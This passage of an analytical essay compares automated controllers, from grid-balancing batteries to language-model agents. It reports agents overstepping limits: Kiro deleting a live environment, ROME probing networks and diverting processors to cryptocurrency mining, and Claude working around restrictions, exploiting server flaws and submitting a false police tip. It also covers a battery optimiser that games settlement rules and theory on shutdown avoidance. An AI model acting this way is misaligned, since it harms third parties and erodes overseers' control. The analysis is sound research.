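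Large batteries appear in the same letter mainly as a growing risk, along with electric boilers and hydrogen plants, but the trade associations said that storage had already joined renewable generators in passive balancing. Tolstrup and colleagues describe a concern in Belgium specific to batteries, which can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the final price is almost certain, and then run at full power. A 10 MW battery that runs for the last three minutes delivers as much energy as one that runs at 2 MW throughout. If many batteries do this together, the average imbalance for the quarter-hour may look acceptable even though the grid gets a large, sudden change in power at the end. Elia is considering limits on how fast batteries may change their output.

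Home batteries take part through companies that control thousands of them together. The master's thesis *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025) studied one such company, Zonneplan, from January 2024 to March 2025. Its estimated revenue from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mostly because charging cost more and partly because regulation state 2 had become more common. In simulations, the same batteries earned more throughout the period by selling reserves to TenneT.

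If that holds in practice, some of the problem may correct itself, since a battery sold as a reserve follows TenneT's signal. Nobody has published the share of the gigawatt swings that came from home batteries. Many small devices following one national price, home batteries included, may also overload the cables in a neighbourhood. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) covers this local congestion.

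### Why traders keep overreacting

Traders lose money when they all react at once. Lips and Lens used a game between two traders to examine whether these losses might teach them to hold back. In the game, a power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short. Each trader can add 150 MW. If one does, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that trader gains an amount $g$. If both do, the grid has a surplus of 100 MW and each loses an amount $l$.

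Suppose a trader expects the other to react with probability $p$. Reacting then earns $(1-p)g-pl$ on average, and staying out earns nothing. The two choices are equally good when

$$p=\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

If both traders react with this probability, $p$, neither can do better by changing it. The chance that both react, and so together overreact, is $p^2$. Under Dutch pricing, $p$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 in the cases Lips and Lens calculated, depending on how quickly the machines moved and how late in the quarter-hour the traders reacted. The chance of an overreaction was therefore between 13% and 50%.

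The game also has stable outcomes in which one trader always reacts and the other never does, but the traders would have to agree on which one reacts. When Lips and Lens simulated traders who learned from repeated play, many came close to one of these outcomes but still overreacted occasionally. They had no reason to change because they were making money overall. Under some learning settings, more than half of the games ended in an overreaction.

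Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing. They also found that slowing the machines made little difference, but this is weaker evidence against the Dutch proposal than it seems, because each trader in their game makes only one decision per disturbance. The game leaves out the rapid cycle in which traders respond to each other's responses, where a speed limit would have most of its effect.

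Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, did include that cycle. They simulated the Belgian grid minute by minute with data from 2023 and added batteries that followed a simple rule. A battery discharged at full power when the latest published price was above one threshold, charged at full power when the price was below another, and otherwise did nothing. The thresholds came from 2022 prices and varied with the owner's willingness to take risks. Prices reached the batteries two minutes late.

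With 200 MW of batteries taking part, Elia's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Beyond that the costs rose, and from 450 MW they were higher than with no batteries. The batteries were still profitable at that point, so their owners had no financial reason to stop. Two alternative price formulas that Elia had proposed produced much the same pattern.

In the simulation, the minute-by-minute imbalances grew as batteries joined, but the quarter-hour averages hardly changed because surpluses and shortages within the same quarter-hour cancelled out. Companies settle their accounts on the quarter-hour average, so the price did not fully reflect the swings the batteries were causing. The simulation left out reserves from neighbouring countries, which might absorb some of the swings on the real grid.

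Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators could encourage control methods that account for a battery's own effect on the market. If a control program predicted that the battery's response would overshoot, it could hold the battery back. But a program that can predict the battery's effect on the price can also use that effect to earn more.

### A battery that moves the price

Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, calculated what a profit-maximising battery would do with that ability. They gave a 10 MW battery a fixed amount of energy to buy or sell in a quarter-hour and let an optimiser choose its power in each minute. In simplified form, the problem was

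$$\max_{p_1,\ldots,p_{15}}\ \lambda(p_1,\ldots,p_{15})\,E,\qquad E=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{t=1}^{15}p_t,\qquad |p_t|\le 10.$$

Here $p_t$ is the battery's power in minute $t$ in megawatts, positive when it discharges, $E$ is the fixed energy in megawatt-hours, and $\lambda$ is the imbalance price. The optimiser calculated $\lambda$ for each possible plan by working out which reserves the operator would activate in response and applying the country's price rules. It had perfect foresight, as it was given every minute's imbalance and all the reserve offers in advance.

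One example uses Belgian data for 25 March 2023, from 8:30 to 8:45 p.m. The grid had a small surplus, and the battery had to charge at an average of 2.6 MW. Charging steadily would have helped the grid and earned money at a price of −€84.75 per MWh. Instead, the optimiser charged the battery in every minute except the seventh, when it discharged at the full 10 MW. Elia already needed more downward reserve in that minute than in any other, and the discharge forced it to use much more expensive offers. The price fell to −€351.26 per MWh.

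One minute could have this effect because the Belgian price was an average weighted by the volume of reserves used. Suppose Elia uses 1 MW of reserve at −€80 in each of 14 minutes and 14 MW at −€600 in the remaining minute. The single minute counts as much as the other 14 together, and the average is −€340.

To make up for the discharge, the battery charged at an average of 3.5 MW in the other 14 minutes. Compared with steady charging, it therefore supported the grid slightly more for most of the quarter-hour, but made the surplus 12.6 MW larger in minute 7.

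Karimi Madahi and colleagues report a gain of €692.9 for this quarter-hour, but the gain at their prices is about €173. Charging at 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour takes 0.65 MWh, which earns about €55 at the original price and €228 at the new one. The reported figure equals the price change multiplied by 2.6 MW, without converting that power to a quarter-hour's energy. The error does not affect the optimiser's choice of when to discharge.

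In another Belgian case, the battery had to charge at an average of 8.9 MW when the surplus was only 4.4 MW. Steady charging would have turned the surplus into a shortage and lost about €305. The optimiser discharged the battery in the first minute, which made Elia activate a slower reserve that stayed active until the end of the quarter-hour. The battery could then charge without reversing the imbalance, and earned €195.

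In the Netherlands, the price for a quarter-hour just after midnight on 17 January 2023 came from upward reserves because the balance delta was rising steadily. The battery was a net seller, but the optimiser charged it in minute 14 to push the price up. The battery made the imbalance worse for most of the quarter-hour and was still paid under Dutch rules. The Dutch price follows the most extreme reserve activation rather than an average, so one expensive minute can affect it more than in Belgium.

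In a second Dutch case, the optimiser both helped and harmed the grid. Running the battery steadily would have caused corrections in both directions and triggered regulation state 2. The optimiser avoided this by keeping the battery idle in minutes when the grid was nearly balanced, but it also worsened the surplus in minute 6 to lower the price. It gained about €550. The same prediction of the battery's effect led to both the manipulation and the restraint that Bruninx and colleagues hoped for.

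### Why fifteen minutes was enough

The optimiser looked only to the end of the quarter-hour. BCOOLER also looked 15 minutes ahead, and the controllers in the Indiana house looked a full day ahead, but none of them modelled how a market would respond to them.

The whole gain came from including the battery's effect on the price $\lambda$. The battery's energy $E$ was fixed, so if the optimiser had treated $\lambda$ as fixed too, every permitted plan would have earned the same amount, and discharging in minute 7 would have brought no advantage. A longer horizon would have let the optimiser plan the use of stored energy better, but this strategy did not need one. It did not need a learned model either, because the researchers wrote the market's rules into the program.

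A real trader would find this harder. Published data arrive late, and other traders may respond within the same minute. The Belgian example also depended on an imbalance so small that a 10 MW battery could have a large effect on it. Karimi Madahi and colleagues illustrate their strategies with selected quarter-hours, which are not enough to estimate a year's profit.

They suggest shortening the settlement period to five minutes. The battery could still discharge in minute 7 and make up the energy within the same five minutes, but the distorted price would then apply to only about a third as much energy. The Dutch trade associations considered this change as a remedy for the swings but set it aside, along with other options they thought too slow or inadequate. The researchers also suggest taking into account how many minutes a company spent helping the grid.

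### Evidence from real markets

Karimi Madahi and colleagues say only that companies could do this "in theory". No one has shown the strategy in operation, and no regulator is known to have found that a battery used it.

At a meeting in February 2025, Energie-Nederland asked TenneT whether traders would stop overshooting if they could see the imbalance in real time. TenneT agreed that they would, but refused to publish the data because companies might then deliberately steer in the opposite direction to create an imbalance that paid them.

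Dutch authorities are already dealing with a related use of market information. TenneT publishes a list of reserve prices, known as the bid ladder, while companies can still change their offers. Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel biedprijsladder* (2026) proposes publishing it only once the offers are final, so that companies can no longer adjust theirs to their rivals'. ACM published a draft decision, *Ontwerpbesluit biedprijsladder*, for consultation in September 2026. The proposal concerns the prices companies ask for reserves, so it is not evidence that batteries have worsened imbalances on purpose.

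The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. ACM doubted that operators could tell whether a unit was reacting to the balance delta. It would be even harder to tell whether a one-minute discharge was meant to move the price, since a battery's owner could have several ordinary reasons for it. An investigator would probably need the trading program and its records.

### Herds and manipulators

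The harm in the Dutch swings was a side effect of many programs responding to the same figure, much as the harm in Iberia came from many relays responding to the same rise in voltage. In the Belgian simulation, batteries with just two price thresholds were enough to produce such swings. Such a battery would fail Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test because it would keep the same thresholds however its actions affected the grid. Many of these batteries together can look coordinated even if none of them has a model of the others.

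The price-moving battery is different because it earned more by causing extra imbalance. No earlier case in a running plant or on a real grid did this. A short rule such as "charge when there is a surplus" fails to predict what the battery did in minute 7, while "maximise the payment" predicts it well, so the optimiser would probably count as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' comparison. It also found different ways to profit under each country's price rules, although the researchers had to program those rules into it.

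This is specification gaming of the market's pricing rules. The battery's owner would get the profit the program was designed to seek. Elia and TenneT intended the price to reward batteries for helping to balance the grid, but they would be paying for trades that made the imbalance worse. A market designer who assumed in every test that a battery's trades don't affect the price would not have found the flaw.

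The optimiser did not seek resources in the sense that worries safety researchers. It earned money but could not spend it, and nothing it could do in one quarter-hour gave it more money, capacity or permissions to use in the next. The owner could spend the profits on more batteries, and then the owner and program together would be gathering resources, as businesses normally do.

The Dutch trading systems read published balance data and prices and change the output of power plants and batteries, but their owners have not published how far ahead the systems plan or what models they use. Operators observed the resulting swings, which the traders' profits did not fully reflect. The simulated Belgian battery was given perfect information about one quarter-hour, controlled only its own power, and planned 15 minutes ahead using a model written by researchers. Its objective left out the added strain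 on the grid, which was calculated, not observed.

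## Language-model agents with the tools of a plant or system operator

The price-moving battery could choose only its own power, and a formula defined success. The people who run a power grid or a data centre, by contrast, get their tasks in ordinary sentences, log in to many systems, read manuals and write short programs when no existing tool does the job. A language-model agent is software that companies set to work in the same way, often with the same passwords.

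### From a sentence to a command

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself it only produces words. Engineers make an agent by putting the model inside a program that carries out some of those words as commands and shows it the results. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on an agent model called ROME, describes such a program. It sends the model the user's request along with saved notes and the session history. The model replies with an answer, a tool call or a job for a helper agent. When the model calls a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the output to the text, and the model then chooses its next step.

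Suppose a building manager types, "The third floor is too warm. Find out why and fix it." An agent might read the temperature records, find that a valve is open but little water is flowing, search the maintenance notes and write a script that speeds up a pump. This is still a feedback loop, but the instruction leaves out most of what the manager cares about, such as the pump's wear, the comfort of the second floor and who may change pump speeds. The agent fills those gaps from patterns learned in training rather than from a technician's experience, and nobody can inspect those patterns the way an engineer can read a PID formula.

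No engineer sets the agent's planning horizon as a number of minutes. ROME's software keeps a to-do file that the agent can read and update across sessions, so a plan can outlast the session it was made in. The agent's expectations about a pump come from general text and whatever it reads on the job, and nobody has fitted them to that pump. Because the agent can write and run code, there is no fixed list of its possible actions, and in practice the permissions on its account limit what it can do.

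An agent like this could also do well on Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. If someone had altered the heating unit to cool the room, the agent could read that the room got colder after it called for heat, and try the opposite. Its network would stay the same, but the growing session text would serve as a memory.

Developers train agents for this flexibility. *Let It Flow* says that an agent facing a software conflict should change strategy "rather than rigidly adhering to an outdated plan", and its training records include recoveries from partial failure. Users want this when a software package is out of date. But a refused permission also reaches the model as a failed step, and the wording of the refusal may be the only sign that the model should stop.

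### What plants and utilities use in late 2026

Industrial agents mostly advise. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) places most deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor equipment, flag anomalies and leave the decision to a person. In its example, an agent detects that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run rather than the time since its last service. The agent recommends a new maintenance schedule, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides.

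Krans and Idzikowski expect agents next to test changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, so that engineers can review the results before changing the real equipment. They think agents that rewrite control logic in real time without human involvement are further off. Even then, they expect people to keep supervising hazardous plants, because a model that works in the normal range can fail at physical extremes. Both work for ACS, a company that builds industrial control systems, so they have little commercial reason to understate how far agents have come, but their forecast is an informed judgement rather than the result of a survey.

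*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first. "AI" here covers more than language models, so language-model agents can account for only part of that use. Results that are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

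Missing records would be a serious problem after an accident. Investigators in Spain could not explain some early disconnections because the owners had no fault records. If an agent were involved, investigators would need the text it read and every command it issued, as well as the readings from the plant.

*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The funding shows that the department wants such tools, but it doesn't establish that control rooms already use them. In Larson's *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, a vendor, argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data.

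Official deployments may not include every AI tool in use. Krans and Idzikowski write that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own initiative, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. An agent on an engineer's laptop could have whatever access the engineer has, and it would not appear in any list of the plant's controllers.

The three cases below come from computing companies, where agents have held real privileges. One happened in production, one happened in training, and one is a group of incidents from testing and internal use. None occurred in a physical control loop.

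### The Amazon outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software, and many of its engineers use the company's own AI coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 (the date given by TechTarget) that internal use of AI tools had caused at least two outages. According to The Standard's summary of that article, engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

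The published accounts do not include the engineers' exact request. According to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In cloud computing, deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to clear a fault, because engineers often keep the build instructions as code. This can be quicker than a repair on a test system, but if the system is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes. If the request did not mention keeping the service running, that may be because no experienced engineer would have needed to be told.

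Amazon replied the next day that the interruption was due to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

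Part of the disagreement over the second event may be about wording. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a repost of the Financial Times text, quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which is a narrower denial. Employees say in the same text that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. In both cases, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected".

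Both sides therefore agree that the permissions were too broad, but they disagree about whether it mattered that an AI agent was using them. Any tool with that access could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an ordinary script deletes something only if a person wrote the deletion into it. On the Financial Times' account, the agent chose the deletion itself, and Amazon's statement doesn't address that point. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which helps on either account because a second person sees the change before it takes effect.

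A related dispute followed over outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" and, citing CNBC, that the reference was removed before the meeting on the outages.

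The outdated wiki may be the more useful warning for industrial plants, since their agents also mostly give advice. A person checking that advice needs another source of information to catch the error. The digital maps at Columbia Gas did not show the regulators' sensing lines, so an agent that planned the work in Lawrence from those maps could have produced a work package that looked complete but had the same fatal omission.

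### Cryptocurrency mining during the training of ROME

ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on servers at Alibaba Cloud. The agent worked on software tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

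The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred across training runs, at no regular time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, they saw the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

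In one episode, the agent connected to an outside machine in a way that could have bypassed some of the network's protections. It also diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The developers list the harms as lost computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure, but give no amounts in their account of the episode.

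ROME comes closer to open-ended resource seeking than any earlier case, because it took computing power that the developers had supplied for something else and turned it towards making money. The building controllers stored cold in walls that the owners had made available for that purpose, and the Yokkaichi program used waste heat that engineers had piped to its column.

It is less clear that the agent mined cryptocurrency because money would help it later, as the definition of resource seeking requires. The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the agent mined as a means to some end, but coins do not help a program pass a software test, and mining took up processors that could have done other work. The developers' account doesn't cover where any coins went, whether the agent tried to spend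 them or what reasons it gave.

The training method offers a duller explanation. In REINFORCE, the basic method that ROME's developers refined, the update after an episode is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $\eta$ is the size of the update, $R$ is the episode's reward and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The same reward multiplies every step's contribution to the update, so if an agent mines coins and then passes its test, both the mining and the useful work become a little more likely. Over many episodes the mining should tend to fade, because it appears in failures as well as successes, but it can persist for some time. The developers' version works on larger chunks of interaction, and it isn't clear whether that would have made such accidents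 rarer.

Hidden mining code in something the agent downloaded could also produce this pattern, since the agent would start the program without choosing to mine. The developers, who saw the full logs, believe the behaviour arose in the agent, and a company has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing incident. Outsiders would need those logs to rule out hidden code.

The developers responded by building training tasks that contained temptations, such as a code-editing job that would be easy to finish by changing a protected system file. They then trained the model on examples of completing the work safely. They had learned of the mining from the firewall, not from their training measurements.

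### Anthropic's agents on real websites

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases involving its model, Claude. The cases involved real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. The paper sorts them into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool.

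*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes agents whose tasks involved finding things on the internet. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One of the sensitive forms was a false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September, in which its models broke into outside systems. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. Because the company found the cases in a review that began in July, Сизов criticises it for knowing too little about what its software was doing at the time.

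Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents. Сизов also reports that Anthropic admitted alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, is not yet sufficient for web search and computer use. OpenAI has had similar trouble with agents that worked together to break into websites to find information.

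One sign of an agent is that it finds another way when someone blocks the first. The gas regulators in Lawrence never did this, and BCOOLER could not get past the limits on its actions. Claude's workarounds also come close to satisfying Bennett's unity condition, since a software flaw, an access token and a shortened link have little in common except that each helped the agent get what its task required.

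The four groups are weaker evidence of resource seeking, because they describe access that Claude used for the task in hand rather than collected for later. Outsiders also can't easily judge how obvious each restriction was, because Anthropic withheld details to protect the websites.

### Instrumental reasoning, imitation or too much access

An agent reasons instrumentally when it takes a step because it predicts that the step will help with its task. Anthropic's workarounds fit this description well, as does a result from the company's September assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Confusion about whether the target was real therefore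 cannot fully explain the model's actions.

According to the same assessment, however, Claude never departed from the exercise it had been given, never tried to hide evidence of its actions, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Claude seems to have pursued the task without enough regard for anybody else, which is dangerous, but it was not seeking power that would outlast the task.

Imitation could explain some of the same behaviour. Language models learn from records of what people do, and people delete environments, look for ways around paywalls and mine cryptocurrency. ROME's developers drew its training material from about a million public code repositories and also used command-line sessions from developer forums, some about system administration. A model may copy a familiar sequence of commands where it serves no purpose, and no one has identified a purpose for ROME's mining.

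A test like the flat-price check on the building controller could help separate these readings. Developers could put the agent back in the same situations in a properly sealed copy of the system and make it clear that coins were worthless. An agent that mined for money should stop, while one repeating a habit might continue. *Let It Flow* describes no such test.

Amazon attributes the December outage to ordinary error combined with too much access, an explanation that doesn't require a theory of the agent's motives. If an agent issues 50 commands on a live system and each has a 1% chance of being a damaging mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance falls to about 5%. On a test system, the same mistakes would do little harm. Amazon's explanation fits the outage better than the other two, although it doesn't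 explain why the agent chose deletion.

Excessive initial access explains Anthropic's cases less well, because an agent that gets past an access token obtains access that nobody had given it. The website's weak protection made this possible, but the agent still had to look for the weakness or recognise it.

The readings can also be true together, since a model can learn a trick from people and then use it because it helps. On the present evidence, the Amazon outage probably happened because the agent chose a poor method and had permissions broad enough for that choice to interrupt service, and Claude's workarounds were probably a means to its assigned tasks. ROME is the hardest of the three to explain because its behaviour looked the most like resource seeking, but the case that the agent had a use for the resource is the weakest.

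These agents read text from logs, web pages and command output, and could change anything their code and permissions let them reach. They planned over a whole task, with no fixed horizon, using general knowledge not fitted to the system they were working on. Their instructions did not account for the interrupted service at Amazon, the diverted processors at Alibaba Cloud or the misuse of other people's websites, all observed on real computer systems.

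## Which design features separated the cases

The language-model agents strayed further from their assigned work than any plant controller did, but they also differed from plant controllers in nearly every respect. The table helps readers find cases similar enough to compare. Its last column separates effects observed in running equipment from those that were simulated or computed.

| Case | Planning horizon | Source of model | What it could change | Resource seeking | Side effects | Evidence |
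|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled thermostats | None | None | One heating or cooling system each | None | Shared peaks in demand | Observed |
| Gas regulators, Lawrence | None | None | One valve each | None | Fires, explosions, one death | Observed |
| Generator controls, Florida and Iberia | None | None | Own valves, output or connection | None | Power swings; a blackout | Observed |
| Indiana house controllers | 24 hours | Engineers' equation fitted to data | One setpoint | Heat stored in the house | Discomfort at the target temperature | Observed |
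| Three-hour cooling example | 0 to 2 hours | Written by hand | Cooling bought each hour | Cooling stored when cheap | Higher peak in the cheap hour | Computed |
| BCOOLER | 15 minutes | Neural networks retrained daily | 12 settings | None reported | None reported; fan energy not counted | Observed |
| Chinese server-room program | None while running | Rule learned from records | Up to 22 settings a room | None reported | More chilled water used | Observed |
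| Yokkaichi column | None while running | Rule learned in a simulator | Two valves | Waste heat piped to the column | Moves that operators could not judge | Observed |
| Dutch trading systems | Not published | Not published | Power of plants and batteries | Trading profit | Gigawatt swings | Observed |
| Belgian threshold batteries | None | None | Own power | Energy stored by a fixed rule | Larger imbalances | Simulated |
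| Price-moving battery | 15 minutes | Market rules written by researchers | Own power | Profit it could not spend | Extra imbalance | Computed |
| Amazon's Kiro | A whole task | General text | Whatever its permissions allowed | None reported | 13-hour interruption | Observed |
| ROME | A whole task | General text and training | Anything its code could reach | Processors diverted to mining | Lost computing power, security breaches | Observed |
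| Claude on real websites | A whole task | General text | Anything its code and web tools could reach | Access used for the task | Misuse of other people's sites | Observed |

Systems that planned further ahead did not always control more settings. The Indiana controllers planned a day ahead and had one setpoint, while BCOOLER looked 15 minutes ahead and had twelve settings. This makes it possible to compare cases in pairs, although no two field cases differ in only one feature.

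### Looking ahead with the same equipment

In the Indiana house, the ordinary thermostat and the predictive controller ran the same heat pump, but only the predictive controller calculated when to heat early. It also had weather forecasts, electricity prices and a penalty for discomfort, so the trial does not isolate the effect of its planning horizon.

The forecasts are an advantage. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause. Its example is a cow in a stream of icy air. A reflex in the cow's brain produces more heat after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin sense the cold air and trigger more heat before the blood cools. A thermostat has only something similar to the brain reflex. A controller that reads a forecast can respond to the cause, and it could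 do so by following a fixed rule, without planning.

The three-hour cooling example removes these differences, and there the horizon alone accounts for the stored cooling.

Many reinforcement learners have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 one step later, such a program compares 1 with $2\gamma$ and waits only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. In the cooling example, storing cooling costs €0.125 now and saves €0.40 an hour later, so a planner that discounted by the hour would do it only if $0.40\gamma>0.125$, or $\gamma>0.31$.

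The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$ and one step an hour, a reward of 2 an hour away is worth 1.8, so the program waits for it instead of taking 1 now. If an engineer shortens the step to five minutes and keeps the same factor, the reward of 2 is twelve steps away and worth $2\times0.9^{12}$, about 0.56, so the program takes the 1. Changing only the step length can therefore create or remove a reason to stockpile.

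However, stockpiling doesn't always show that a program plans. The Belgian threshold batteries stored energy whenever the price fell below a set figure. They didn't predict prices themselves, because researchers had already used the previous year's prices to set the thresholds.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

The cooling planner stored for one known need, but the broader worry about goal-directed systems is that almost any goal gives them a reason to keep options open and gather resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this.

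Turner and colleagues use a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between them. Each state has a reward, and the program follows an optimal policy. They keep the environment fixed, shuffle the rewards among the states, and count how often each action is optimal.

Suppose a program must choose between two corridors. The first leads to one room and the second to a choice of two, and the program stays permanently in the room it enters. Each corridor and room has a reward drawn independently from the same range. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the corridor's reward counts, so each corridor is the better choice half the time. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, almost all the value comes from the room. The second corridor leads to two of the three rooms, so it is the better choice two times in three.

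The general theorem covers actions that lead to separate parts of an environment. If the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, then the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many shufflings of the rewards. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

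$V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward the program can get from $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the state of being permanently switched off has a power of 1/2. A state where the program can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

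Shutdown is usually a poor choice for a program that maximises its long-run average reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a small environment with four states where a program could remain forever, only one of which is being switched off. The paper proves that avoiding the off state is optimal there for at least three-quarters of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states, up from an earlier bound of a half.

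These results concern options, and Turner and colleagues label the further step to gathering resources at other people's expense a conjecture. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent can want to be well placed for its goals and also want to save whales, and that valuing options is far from causing a catastrophe to keep them. Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem is hard to fix, since designers might replace the single off state with a large network of connected states, which would give a program that valued options less reason to avoid shutdown.

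Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power helps with most goals. Using decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, Tarsney finds some truth in it. But we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

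A program with twelve settings in a cooling plant is far from that position. BCOOLER also does not meet the conditions of the shutdown result, because its networks forecast power use and plant readings and had no representation of being switched off, and its engineers did not draw its reward at random. For a controller like this, reading the objective and the list of actions is more informative than a theorem about most goals. The theorem is more useful when nobody can read the objective. Language-model agents are closer to that case, although they are not optimal and nobody can list their states.

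### Predicting one's own effect

The threshold batteries and the price-moving battery used the same kind of equipment in the Belgian market. The threshold batteries reacted to the published price. The price-moving battery's optimiser calculated how each plan would change that price and, unlike the threshold batteries, deliberately made an imbalance worse.

The optimiser also planned over 15 minutes, had perfect information and handled one 10 MW battery, while the simulation contained hundreds of megawatts of interacting capacity. But within the calculation, the optimiser would discharge at the wrong moment only if it predicted its own effect on the price, so that prediction explains the manipulation without any change in horizon or actions.

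It would be convenient if designers could rule out such behaviour by keeping programs short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show why that may fail. They study learners that can improve their scores by changing the inputs they will later receive. In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
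|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to 0. A learner that ignored future rewards would always defect, and a basic learning method did so.

They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate kept giving themselves better starting positions, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, cooperation often spread, even though each learner's discount factor was still 0.

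Q-learning, another short-sighted method, sometimes cooperated without any outer loop. In three of five runs shown, it settled into cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats itself sees many cases of cooperating after cooperating, which earn 0, and of defecting after defecting, which earn −0.5. Its records can make cooperating look as good as defecting because they don't separate the effect of a move from the situation in which the learner usually makes it. BCOOLER's early networks had a related problem because their data came from a controller that always responded to the same conditions in the same way.

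Moving the learners between copies of the environment removed most of the effect, because each learner's investment then benefited whichever learner came next. This method did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made readers' interests drift faster. The experiments show that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee that a learner will pursue only immediate reward. However, these are toy environments into which Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift, so the results can't establish how often this happens in industry.

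The result is still relevant to trading. Suppose a company ran many versions of a trading program and each month copied the settings of the most profitable ones. Versions whose timing happened to push the price in their favor would spread, even if none of them predicted the price. An explicit model of its own influence was enough to make the calculated battery a manipulator, but selection might also produce one. No published case shows a trading company doing this.

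### Having more kinds of action

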